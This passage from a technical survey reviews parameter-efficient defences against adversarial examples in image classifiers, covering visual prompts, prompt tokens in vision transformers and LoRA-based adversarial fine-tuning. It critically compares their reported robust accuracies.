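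### Did the attack include the selection rule?

The 34.75% robust accuracy is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not state how the test attack treated the prompts. They define robust accuracy as accuracy on prompted adversarial examples "against the victim model", which leaves several possibilities. The attack may have targeted the network without a prompt, which the defender then added. It may have held the true class's prompt fixed, as the training attack does. Or it may have targeted the full defense, including the choice among ten prompts.

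Only an attack on the whole procedure is a full test. Such an attacker would look for an allowed $x'$ that maximises

$$\max_{k\neq y} f_k(x'+p_k) - f_y(x'+p_y),$$

and would succeed as soon as this became positive. For the cat photograph, an attack that considers only the "cat" prompt has to lower the confidence in "cat" far enough on its own. The stronger attack can at the same time raise the confidence in "dog" under the "dog" prompt, or use whichever of the nine wrong prompts is easiest to promote. C-AVP offers little protection against this, since its penalties, as written, apply the selection rule to clean images only.

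If the test left out the selection rule, the true robust accuracy is probably well below 34.75%. The tests also used only PGD, not AutoAttack, and accuracy was still falling, from 34.51% at 50 steps to 33.63% at 100. Nobody appears to have published a re-test of C-AVP, but results for similar defences give some reason for doubt. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined defences that optimise something for each test image and found none that significantly improved on static ones.

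*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) also uses class-wise prompts, but applies them to an image's frequency spectrum, where amplitude gives the strength of each wave pattern and phase gives its position. The method trains a phase prompt and an amplitude prompt for each class, and weights them during training according to how robust the model is under each. At test time, the model first classifies the image without a prompt, then adds the prompts for the predicted class and classifies it again. This avoids trying every class's prompts. However, a non-robust backbone usually mislabels an attacked image, so the model would add the wrong prompts. The method therefore works only if the wrong prompts still lead to the right answer, or if the backbone is already somewhat robust.

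### Prompting a robust model

The geometric argument also implies that a prompted network should inherit robustness from a backbone that already has it, because a fixed shift leaves flat regions flat just as it leaves steep regions steep. Li and colleagues tested this by training prompts for new datasets on frozen ImageNet classifiers, both ordinary and adversarially trained. The prompted networks were robust only when the backbone was adversarially trained, even though Li and colleagues had trained those prompts on clean images.

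Their robustness figures look high because they cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. On German traffic signs, a prompted robust ResNet-50 kept 74.42% of its correct answers under attack, but it had been right on only 17.64% of the images beforehand. Multiplying the two gives the usual robust accuracy, 13.1%. The last column below gives this product for three datasets, all with iterative label mapping.

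| Dataset | Clean, ordinary ResNet-50 | Clean, robust ResNet-50 | Robust accuracy, robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 26.23% | 17.70% | 6.1% |
| Traffic signs | 53.94% | 17.64% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.87% | 11.51% | 7.0% |

These are low numbers, and the attack was only single-step FGSM. PGD would probably have lowered them further.

When the prompt was trained adversarially as well, robust accuracy, calculated by the same multiplication, rose from 6.1% to 8.6% on flowers and from 7.9% to 9.1% on a texture dataset, but fell from 10.5% to 9.2% on breeds of cats and dogs. Training took about six times as long. Li and colleagues do not think the results justify the extra time and propose changing the label mapping instead. Their mapping merges neighbouring ImageNet classes into groups of 3 to 15, depending on the dataset, and scores each group by its highest-scoring class. Without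 adversarial training of the prompt, this gave 7.8% on flowers, 10.4% on textures and 12.9% on cats and dogs, which is better than adversarial training on all but flowers.

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness*, are more positive about adversarial training. They found that reprogrammed models became more robust when the source model was robust, and also when training used adversarial examples from the new task. Both papers, however, achieve robustness by starting from a backbone that someone else has already put through full adversarial training. Among the figures above for non-robust backbones, C-AVP's 34.75% is still the highest, though the doubts about its test remain.

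### Black-box prompting and the smoothing claim

Like denoisers, prompts can serve models that are available only through a paid service, if the defender can train them without gradients. Oh, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting*, use a small network, the Coordinator, that generates a separate prompt for each image and covers all of it. The Coordinator has about 9,000 trainable parameters, compared with 69,000 for an ordinary border prompt. To train it, they change all its parameters $\phi$ at once by a small amount $c$ in a random direction $\Delta$, whose entries are +1 or −1, and query the service on both sides:

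$$\hat g = \frac{L(\phi+c\Delta)-L(\phi-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta .$$

BlackVIP estimates gradients with two queries per image, whereas the coordinate-by-coordinate estimate of Zhang and colleagues took 192. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors largely cancel over many steps. On 14 datasets, with 16 training images per class, BlackVIP raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.6% to 64.0%. A border prompt trained with true gradients reached 71.1%. Training with estimated gradients also needed about 50 times as many iterations as training with true gradients.

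The "robust" in the title refers mainly to changes in the data, such as digits whose background colours no longer match those seen in training. But Oh and colleagues also claim a guarantee against small perturbations. Late in training, they argue, stochastic gradient descent makes the prompt wander around its optimum with approximately Gaussian noise. A prompted classifier then resembles randomized smoothing, and they derive a certified radius

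$$R = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

This is the denoised smoothing formula with $\sigma$ replaced by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the prompt's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the noise variance in the direction where it is smallest.

The guarantee does not carry over to the classifier people would use. Oh and colleagues concede in a footnote that both kinds of prompt classify with a single pattern in practice, so there is no vote to certify. That pattern is fixed after training, which makes the classifier deterministic. They suggest storing prompts from the last few iterations and averaging the predictions, which would at least restore some of the randomness.

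Even with a vote, the formula gives a radius of zero. CLIP receives 150,528 pixel values, and a border prompt varies at most 69,000 of them, so the noise at every pixel in the centre has zero variance and $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero. The Coordinator's prompts cover the whole image, but in the linear approximation that the proof uses, 9,000 parameters can vary the image in at most 9,000 independent directions. The other directions have no noise, and an attacker can use them. The derivation also inverts the covariance matrix, which is impossible when an eigenvalue is zero.

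Oh and colleagues support the claim with an experiment on satellite images, in which prompted classifiers withstood noise of limited Euclidean length better than the unprompted model. Noise is a far weaker test than an attack, because in 150,528 dimensions a random change typically moves the loss, to a first approximation, about 1/388 as much as the worst change of the same length.

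## Prompt tokens inside vision transformers

The attention layers mix prompt tokens with the image patches, so prompt tokens, unlike a pixel prompt, can change how much the frozen network's output changes when the pixels change.

### Tokens at the input or at every layer

A ViT-B represents each image patch as a vector of 768 numbers and passes the sequence of patches through 12 layers. *Visual Prompt Tuning* describes two places to add the trained tokens. In the shallow version, they join the sequence before the first layer and pass through every layer with the patches. In the deep version, each layer has its own trained tokens, which replace the previous layer's outputs for its tokens. With 50 tokens, the shallow version trains 50 × 768 = 38,400 parameters, or 0.04% of the network. The deep version trains twelve times as many, 460,800 or 0.53%. Both versions also train a new linear classifier.

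Prefix tuning is a variant of the deep version. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with all the keys, then outputs an average of the values, weighted by how well the keys match. Prefix tuning adds its trained vectors only to the keys and values, so they influence the patches but have no outputs of their own. If they receive a share $a$ of a patch's attention, the attention output for that patch changes from $o$ to

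$$(1-a)\,o + a\,p,$$

where $p$ is a weighted average of the trained values. The correction varies from image to image, because $a$ and $p$ depend on the patch's query. A large $a$ also shrinks the part of the output that comes from the image, including whatever the attacker put there.

A few tokens can be enough on ordinary tasks. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, the deep version beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 image-recognition tasks, all with unaltered images. But *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024) reports that the method is sensitive to the tokens' initial values and number. Computation also grows with the number of tokens, according to *Do We Really Need a Large Number of Visual Prompts?* (2023). A ViT-B usually processes 196 patches, so 50 extra tokens make the sequence about a quarter longer.

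### Attacking through the prompt

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, first combined prompt tokens with two existing defences, standard adversarial training and TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Both used attacks that followed the gradient of the network without its prompt tokens.

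On CIFAR-10, a ViT-B with prompt tokens at every layer, trained with TRADES, had 92.64% clean accuracy and 89.65% accuracy under ten-step PGD. However, the one-step attack FGSM lowered accuracy further, to 85.93%, which is a warning sign that the PGD result may overstate robustness.

Eskandar and colleagues then computed the attack through the tokens, written $\theta_p$:

$$x'_p = x + \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L_{CE}\big(f(\theta_p,\,x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

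This attack is still PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but it takes the gradient from a different network. Accuracy fell to 3.17%. With tokens at the input layer alone, accuracy was 1.01% for TRADES and 1.15% for standard adversarial training, although FGSM without the tokens had left both at about 79%.

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the earlier, higher figures to gradient obfuscation. That diagnosis is debatable, because ordinary PGD through the complete network broke the defence, so the defended network had usable gradients. The first attack had targeted a different network. One-step adversarial examples often transfer to another network better than many-step ones, which could explain why FGSM did more damage. Although Eskandar and colleagues call their attack adaptive, it matches the usual inner maximisation of adversarial training.

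### The ADAPT training loss

ADAPT, their own method, trains the tokens against this stronger attack. (A different method with the same name, in *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), tunes text prompts for CLIP.) Its loss has a clean term and an adversarial term:

$$L_{ADAPT} = L_p\big(f(\theta_p,x),\,y\big) + \lambda\,L_{adv}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms of the combined loss. At each step, the trainer computes attacked images against the model with its current tokens, then updates the tokens, the patch embedding (the first layer of the backbone) and the classifier on top to lower this loss.

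There are two versions of the adversarial term. The cross-entropy version, ADAPT-CE, is the ordinary classification loss on the attacked image, $L_{CE}(f(\theta_p,x'_p),y)$. The other version, ADAPT-KL, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the predictions for the attacked and clean images:

$$L_{adv} = L_{KL}\big(f(\theta_p,x'_p),\,f(\theta_p,x)\big).$$

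Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 on a photograph of a cat, and an attack changes none of its output probabilities. The cross-entropy term on the clean image is then $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, while the KL term is zero. The KL term rewards consistent predictions, even wrong ones, so only the cross-entropy term pushes the network towards the right answer.

ADAPT-CE has the same form as the loss that Chen and colleagues used for their universal pixel prompt, and ADAPT-KL closely resembles TRADES, so neither loss is very new. Most of the improvement over the failed defences comes from including the tokens in the attack.

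### Results beside full adversarial fine-tuning

The CIFAR-10 results below are for ViT-B, in percentages. Every attack is computed through the prompt tokens when the model has them. CW is the same attack with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

| Method | Parameters trained | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
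| Tokens, standard adversarial training | 820,000 | 94.84 | 3.04 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| Tokens, TRADES | 820,000 | 92.64 | 3.17 | 1.85 | 4.20 |
| ADAPT-CE | 820,000 | 79.05 | 38.27 | 35.94 | 19.90 |
| ADAPT-KL | 820,000 | 68.43 | 40.21 | 35.90 | 18.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, standard adversarial training | 86 million | 82.42 | 53.41 | 46.67 | 34.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 86 million | 84.02 | 54.19 | 47.45 | 36.48 |

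The perturbation budget is probably the usual 8/255, since full fine-tuning gives almost the same clean and PGD accuracy as it did for Yuan and colleagues.

Eskandar and colleagues describe their result, about 40% robust accuracy with about 1% of the parameters, as competitive with full fine-tuning. The 40% is accuracy under ten-step PGD, where ADAPT-KL is 14 points below the better fully fine-tuned network. Under AutoAttack, both versions of ADAPT are below 20%, at best a little over half the accuracy of full fine-tuning. ADAPT-KL is two points more accurate than ADAPT-CE under PGD but two points less accurate under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is also more than ten points lower, so ADAPT-CE is the better version on CIFAR-10.

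AutoAttack also took 18 to 19 points off the fully fine-tuned networks, but only three off the model from Mądry and colleagues. Ten-step PGD was evidently a weak test for all the networks in the table, including the baselines for ADAPT.

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ADAPT trails full fine-tuning on both:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | CW |
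|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ADAPT-CE | 60.20 | 22.15 | 19.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADAPT-KL | 50.63 | 21.77 | 17.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 65.50 | 32.89 | 28.93 |
| Imagenette | ADAPT-CE | 59.95 | 31.34 | 28.25 |
| Imagenette | ADAPT-KL | 63.16 | 37.61 | 34.01 |
| Imagenette | Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 82.40 | 53.40 | 43.60 |

ADAPT-KL does better than ADAPT-CE on Imagenette and worse on CIFAR-100, so neither version is the safe choice for a new dataset. ADAPT-CE's clean accuracy is about five points below that of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and 22 points below on Imagenette.

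Replacing ViT-B with the larger ViT-L, which has 307 million parameters, raised ADAPT-KL's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 by only one point, to 41.16%. Full fine-tuning gained half a point from the same change.

### Why tokens at every layer do better

Deep tokens outnumber input tokens, so their number alone could make them better. To test this, Eskandar and colleagues kept the total at 96 tokens and spread them over more and more layers. Each run on CIFAR-10 trained about 81,000 parameters, including the classifier.

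| Layers with tokens | Tokens per layer | Clean | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 27.33 | 18.34 |
| 2 | 48 | 32.74 | 21.07 |
| 4 | 24 | 40.03 | 24.83 |
| 6 | 16 | 40.78 | 25.49 |
| 8 | 12 | 41.14 | 25.68 |
| 12 | 8 | 40.24 | 25.17 |

Spreading the tokens across layers raised robust accuracy by up to seven points, and nearly all of the gain came from the first four layers. Eskandar and colleagues argue that this is because input tokens only change the vulnerable backbone's input, while deeper tokens modify the backbone itself.

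Adding tokens at later layers may also help because an attacker cannot alter the values of these fresh tokens by changing the image. Input tokens attend to the patches, so from the second layer on, their values depend on the image and the attacker can influence them. This would not explain why the gain stops after four layers, though with a fixed total number of tokens, each additional layer also leaves fewer for the others.

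### How much the patch embedding contributes

ADAPT trains the patch embedding along with the tokens, so the backbone is not entirely frozen. The patch embedding turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, it has 768 × 768 weights and 768 offsets, or 590,592 parameters. ADAPT's total of 820,000 trained parameters is consistent with the patch embedding plus 25 tokens at each of the 12 layers (230,400 parameters). About 72% of what ADAPT trains is therefore part of the original network.

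The ablation on CIFAR-10 gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD with and without this layer. The parameter counts are approximate and exclude the classification head.

| Trained parts | Parameters | ADAPT-CE | ADAPT-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the input | 19,000 | 15.24 | 9.54 |
| Tokens at every layer | 230,000 | 26.75 | 29.25 |
| Tokens at the input, patch embedding | 600,000 | 29.44 | 30.31 |
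| Tokens at every layer, patch embedding | 820,000 | 38.27 | 40.21 |

Training the patch embedding adds about 11 points with tokens at every layer, which is more than a quarter of the headline figure. With tokens only at the input, it adds 14 points for ADAPT-CE and 21 for ADAPT-KL. Starting from input tokens alone, training this one layer helps more than extending the tokens to all 12 layers, although it also takes more parameters. No run trained the patch embedding without tokens, so the ablation doesn't show how much it would achieve alone.

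The patch embedding layer may matter partly because every pixel change passes through it. The layer is linear, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can move each of the layer's outputs by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights behind that output. Training the layer can reduce its weights on the pixel patterns that attacks exploit. Adding prompt tokens cannot do this, because they join the sequence after the layer.

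When the patch embedding is frozen too, the prompt tokens give at most 29.25% robust accuracy, with 58.40% clean accuracy. This is the fairer figure for prompt tokens on a frozen non-robust backbone, but the ablation did not test it with AutoAttack. *NAP-Tuning* (2025), which applied the idea to CLIP, also needed an extra module to clean up the image tokens. Without it, training against five-step PGD collapsed to near-random accuracy.

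### Robustness Tokens

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) defends against a more limited attacker. Many applications build on the same public backbones, so an attacker can download one, compute adversarial examples on it and use them against an application whose exact details the attacker doesn't know. The defence is to add a few trained tokens at the input layer and keep them secret.

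Training needs no labels. Let $f$ be the public network's feature extractor, $r$ the secret tokens and $x^{adv}$ an image attacked through $f$ without the tokens. The trainer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\cos\big(f([r,x]),\,f(x)\big) + \cos\big(f([r,x^{adv}]),\,f(x)\big)\Big].$$

The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were, and the second moves the features of attacked images back toward those of clean images.

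This takes very little training. Pulfer and colleagues trained ten tokens, or 7,680 parameters in a base-sized network, on 1,600 ImageNet images. Training levelled off in just under 200 steps of eight images each. A single token helped a great deal, and using more than ten brought little or no further gain.

The tokens were tested mainly on DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels, with a linear ImageNet classifier trained on its features. With the base-sized network, the tokens lowered clean accuracy only from 83.4% to 83.1%. Accuracy rose from 0% to 50.0% under PGD and from 0.9% to 46.4% under AutoAttack. Larger networks gained more, with one version of the largest rising from 0.9% to 69.9% under PGD.

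These figures can't be compared with ADAPT's. Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker knows the public network, but every attack ignores the tokens. The PGD attack was also weaker than an ordinary attack with the same budget of 8/255. The researchers kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image distortion, at 40 decibels or more, which limits the root-mean-square change to 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.6 units out of 255. In an ordinary attack it can be as high as 8.

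Pulfer and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploit massive activations, a few internal values far larger than the rest. They examined only one image for each large network. In DINOv2, the attack sharply reduced these values, and the tokens restored them to roughly their normal size. If the tokens generally work this way, they repair one kind of damage, and an attacker who knows about them could look for a way to cause a different kind.

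### If the attacker learns the tokens

The defence probably offers very little protection against an attacker who has the tokens. Pulfer and colleagues did not publish a test against such an attacker, but Eskandar and colleagues examined defences built in much the same way, with tokens trained against attacks on the network without them. The accuracy of those defences fell to between 1% and 3% once the attack included the tokens. The feature-guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues failed in the same way.

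Pulfer and colleagues concede that an attacker without the exact tokens might train a substitute set, since training is quick, but argue that the defender can vary the number of tokens, their training settings and the layers that receive them. This variation helps less if adversarial examples computed with one set of tokens also work against another. They may well do so, because training pushes every set towards the same target, the public network's clean features.

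Keeping the tokens secret also doesn't protect against attacks that only query the defended model. An attacker could run the gradient-free Square Attack on it, for example, without knowing that the tokens exist. Pulfer and colleagues ran this attack only on the public network, as part of AutoAttack.

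## Adapters and low-rank updates inside vision transformers

Unlike prompt tokens, LoRA changes the weight matrices of a vision transformer, so it can alter how much a layer's output changes when its input changes.

### How a low-rank update can weaken an attack

With LoRA, training changes only the low-rank correction $BA$ to a frozen matrix $W$. Suppose an attack shifts the layer's input by a vector $\delta$. The frozen layer's output would shift by $W\delta$, while the adapted layer's output shifts by $(W+BA)\delta$. If attacks always pushed the input along a single direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), training could cancel their effect with

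$$BA = -W v v^{\top},$$

because then $(W+BA)v = Wv - Wv = 0$. This correction has rank 1, so at rank 32 a matrix with 768 inputs could ignore up to 32 such directions. It would also lose whatever clean images contain in those directions, and the directions would be the same for every image. Real attacks probably use many more than 32, in which case a low-rank update can only weaken them.

An adapter has a similar bottleneck. It adds $U\varphi(Dh)$ to a vector $h$ inside the network, where $D$ compresses $h$ to a few numbers, $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function and $U$ expands the result back to the size of $h$. Unlike a LoRA update, an adapter cannot be merged into the existing weights after training, because $\varphi$ is nonlinear.

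LoRA in a vision transformer usually adds low-rank updates to the query, key and value matrices of each attention block and the two matrices of each feed-forward block. The patch embedding, classification head and normalisation layers then keep their parameters from the non-robust backbone.

### Layer normalisation and LNLoRA

A vision transformer normalises every vector before each attention block and each feed-forward block. It subtracts the mean of the vector's values, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each value by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Yuan and colleagues compared the average absolute value of each kind of parameter in each layer between an ordinarily trained ViT-B and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. The normalisation scales and offsets were particularly different in five repetitions of the experiment.

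Plain LoRA has trouble compensating for frozen scales. If adversarial training would multiply the 768 scales by factors $c_1,\dots,c_{768}$, the next matrix would have to change by

$$W\,\mathrm{diag}(c_1-1,\dots,c_{768}-1)$$

to have the same effect. This change can have a rank as high as 768, while LoRA at rank 32 can supply only a rough approximation.

Yuan and colleagues therefore put a trainable normalisation layer in front of the LoRA matrices and called the module LNLoRA:

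$$h = Wx + BA\left(\alpha\cdot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the input's values, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the new scales and offsets.

The correction cannot provide the full-rank rescaling described above because it still passes through the rank-32 bottleneck. Multiplying the columns of $A$ by the scales $\alpha$ gives another matrix of the same size, which training could have produced without the scales. The module only adds a constant offset, $BA\beta$, and the normalisation of $x$ itself, though the extra scales might still make training easier.

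The normalisation also prevents merging. If every value in $x$ doubles, $Wx$ doubles but the normalised vector stays the same, so no fixed matrix can replace the two terms. The finished network has to compute the LNLoRA branch separately for every image. Yuan and colleagues consider this overhead negligible.

As evidence for their explanation, they report that training with LNLoRA brings a model's weights closer to those of a fully fine-tuned model than training with LoRA does. But to measure this distance, they merged the module's scales and offsets into the network's own normalisation layers, which gives a different network from the one they trained. They did not include a more direct test, which would train the existing normalisation layers together with plain LoRA.

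### FullLoRA compared with full fine-tuning

FullLoRA places LNLoRA modules in the patch embedding, the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks and the classification head. At rank 32, it trains 4.85 million parameters in a ViT-B. Yuan and colleagues trained it only on adversarial examples, which they generated with ten-step PGD, and tested it at 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B.

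| Dataset | AutoAttack, full fine-tuning | AutoAttack, LoRA | AutoAttack, FullLoRA | Clean, full fine-tuning | Clean, LoRA | Clean, FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26 | 45.13 | 46.97 | 82.83 | 84.11 | 87.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49 | 22.53 | 25.80 | 61.02 | 63.91 | 61.23 |
| TinyImageNet | 22.07 | 18.42 | 20.80 | 44.79 | 45.12 | 45.25 |
| Imagenette | 67.60 | 60.00 | 64.02 | 93.40 | 94.00 | 93.48 |
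| ImageNet | 47.39 | 42.32 | 45.17 | 73.82 | 73.84 | 73.98 |

Plain LoRA trails full adversarial fine-tuning by 3 to 8 points under AutoAttack. FullLoRA closes half to two-thirds of that gap, leaving it 1.3 to 3.6 points behind. Yuan and colleagues call this comparable robustness, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10. The largest gap is on Imagenette, but the test set there had only 500 images, so each point represents five images.

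Robust accuracy on ImageNet is surprisingly high. Despite the 1,000 classes, it is almost the same as on CIFAR-10 and more than twice that on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The backbone had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it had no new task to learn, but that may not fully explain the result.

The PGD attacks compute gradients through the whole network, including the LoRA modules, so they test the whole defence. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was about 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 for both FullLoRA and full fine-tuning. FullLoRA's robust accuracy was 59.46% under ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from queries. ZOO was much weaker than PGD, so this result gives no sign of gradient masking.

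Both LoRA and FullLoRA had higher clean accuracy than full fine-tuning on all five datasets, though often by less than a point. The largest gain was 4.3 points, for FullLoRA on CIFAR-10. A small update may preserve more of the pretrained features, or it may trade some robustness for clean accuracy. The advantage depends on the network. With ViT-S, a smaller transformer, FullLoRA's clean accuracy was 78.97%, about a point below the 79.94% for full fine-tuning. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.95%, compared with 46.22% for full fine-tuning and 41.37% for LoRA.

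### Placement, rank and other small updates

Yuan and colleagues extended plain LoRA to the head and the patch embedding, then added the normalisation. The results come from single runs of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, so the last row differs slightly from the five-run average above.

| Trained modules | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in attention and feed-forward blocks | 4.72 million | 84.11 | 45.13 |
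| The same, plus the head | 4.74 million | 84.36 | 45.59 |
| The same, plus the patch embedding | 4.74 million | 84.21 | 45.67 |
| The same, plus both | 4.77 million | 85.55 | 46.26 |
| LNLoRA in all of these places (FullLoRA) | 4.85 million | 87.12 | 46.94 |

The wider placement accounts for 1.1 points of the improvement under AutoAttack, and the normalisation for 0.7. Training the patch embedding matters much less here than in ADAPT, where it added about 11 points under PGD. LoRA already changes the weight matrices in all 12 layers, which prompt tokens can't do.

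Training only the patch embedding gave 15.13% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training only the existing normalisation layers gave 20.97%. Clean accuracy was poor, at 41.14% and 35.64% respectively. The normalisation parameters may differ a lot between ordinary and robust networks, but changing them alone is not enough to make an ordinary network robust.

Yuan and colleagues also adversarially trained two other small updates. One, Aurora, writes the weight changes as a sum of very simple components and has only about 90,000 trainable parameters. It reached 39.87% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which is 83% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning. ADAPT has nine times as many trainable parameters, but in its own experiments it reached at best 55% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning with TRADES. The training set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that changing weights throughout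 the network uses parameters more efficiently than adding tokens. On CIFAR-100, however, Aurora reached 17.52%, only 64% of full fine-tuning's robust accuracy.

UniPELT combines adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA. It has 11.42 million parameters, more than twice as many as LoRA alone, but its robust accuracy was slightly lower than LoRA's on CIFAR-10, at 44.63%, and clearly lower on Imagenette, at 55.40%. The comparison doesn't show how adapters would do by themselves, because Yuan and colleagues didn't test that.

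A higher rank helps FullLoRA up to a point:

| Rank | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52 | 45.10 |
| 16 | 2.46 million | 85.93 | 45.82 |
| 32 | 4.85 million | 87.12 | 46.94 |
| 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82 | 47.12 |

FullLoRA at rank 8 matches plain LoRA at rank 32 with about a quarter of the parameters. Doubling the rank from 32 to 64 adds less than 0.2 points, although full fine-tuning is still more than a point ahead. This suggests that rank is not the only obstacle. The learning rate or the length of training may also have limited the larger modules, since Yuan and colleagues kept the same schedule throughout.

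### Re-runs by other researchers

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* repeated the comparison at the same rank and perturbation budget and found that LNLoRA's advantage over plain LoRA almost disappeared. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack. Swin-B is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows.

| Network and dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LNLoRA |
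|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 41.16 | 38.63 | 39.07 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 40.53 | 34.97 | 35.36 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 35.92 | 29.85 | 29.84 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 22.58 | 19.76 | 19.80 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 14.92 | 4.89 | 5.73 |

LNLoRA gains less than half a point in every case except TinyImageNet, where both methods fail. The clean results also disagree with those of Yuan and colleagues. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, LoRA's clean accuracy was 79.51%, more than five points below full fine-tuning.

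The learning rate may explain much of this. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA and FullLoRA. The 2026 paper gives a single initial rate, 0.04, which is probably far too low for LoRA. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full matrix $W$. A small step of full fine-tuning with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\lVert G\rVert^2$. LoRA starts with $B=0$, so only $B$ has a nonzero gradient, $GA^{\top}$, and the first step lowers the loss by about

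$$\eta\,\lVert GA^{\top}\rVert^2 .$$

Common LoRA software initializes the entries of $A$ randomly with variance $1/(3k)$, where $k$ is the number of inputs. For $k=768$ and rank 32, the expected improvement is then $32/(3\times 768)$, or 1/72, of what full fine-tuning achieves with the same learning rate. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio changes as $B$ grows and depends on the software's settings, but it agrees well with the fifty-fold difference that Yuan and colleagues chose.

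The TinyImageNet result also looks like a result of insufficient training. The LoRA model kept 55.53% clean accuracy but had hardly any robustness, as expected if training had not moved it far enough from the non-robust backbone. The 2026 paper instead attributes this to the low-rank constraint, which it says becomes inadequate when the new task is far from the pretraining data. However, plain LoRA reached 18.42% on TinyImageNet in the earlier experiments, although those used larger images.

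Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) re-ran FullLoRA separately in *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* and found that it helped under PGD-20 and CW but not under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, FullLoRA had 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 48.63% for plain LoRA. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 47.25% for plain LoRA, 47.14% for FullLoRA and 48.55% for full fine-tuning. Their fully fine-tuned model also had 87.22% clean accuracy, so it beat the FullLoRA model of Yuan and colleagues on both clean and robust accuracy. The four-point clean advantage of Yuan and colleagues' model may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

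The LoRA baseline of Lv and colleagues may include more than LoRA. They list 9.36 million trainable parameters at rank 16, while low-rank matrices in the usual five places need only 2.36 million. They describe freezing "most" of the pretrained weights, and their pseudocode updates the backbone's weights along with the new modules. The remaining seven million parameters could be original weights that they left trainable, which would make LoRA and FullLoRA harder to tell apart.

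### HyperAT: one network that generates several LoRAs

Lv and colleagues' method, HyperAT, combines four forms of adversarial training: the standard form; TRADES; MART, which gives more weight to examples that the model misclassifies; and DKL, which uses a reworked Kullback–Leibler penalty. Training a separate LoRA for each would quadruple the training time, so HyperAT trains a hypernetwork, a small network that outputs the weights of another network.

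The hypernetwork receives a vector $\nu$ that encodes the training method, the layer and the position within the layer, and returns the two LoRA matrices for that place:

$$(A,\,B) = (W^A\nu,\; W^B\nu).$$

The trained matrices $W^A$ and $W^B$ are shared between layers. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one of the four methods at random for the current batch of images.
2. Generate its LoRA matrices and attack the images through the resulting network.
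3. Compute that method's loss and update the hypernetwork and the encoding of the methods.
4. After the last epoch, generate all four sets of LoRA matrices and average them into one.

A variant, HyperAT+, replaces the equal average with weights for each method and layer. It sets these weights in seven further steps on a few attacked training images, keeping everything else fixed.

Lv and colleagues claim that HyperAT can surpass full fine-tuning. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.29% for HyperAT, 50.47% for HyperAT+ and 49.21% for the best fully fine-tuned model, which was trained with DKL. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 27.22%, 27.58% and 26.22%. They report an improvement of 7 to 8% over standard full fine-tuning, but the gain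 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is 1.7 points. The gains under all three attacks add up to 7.7 points.

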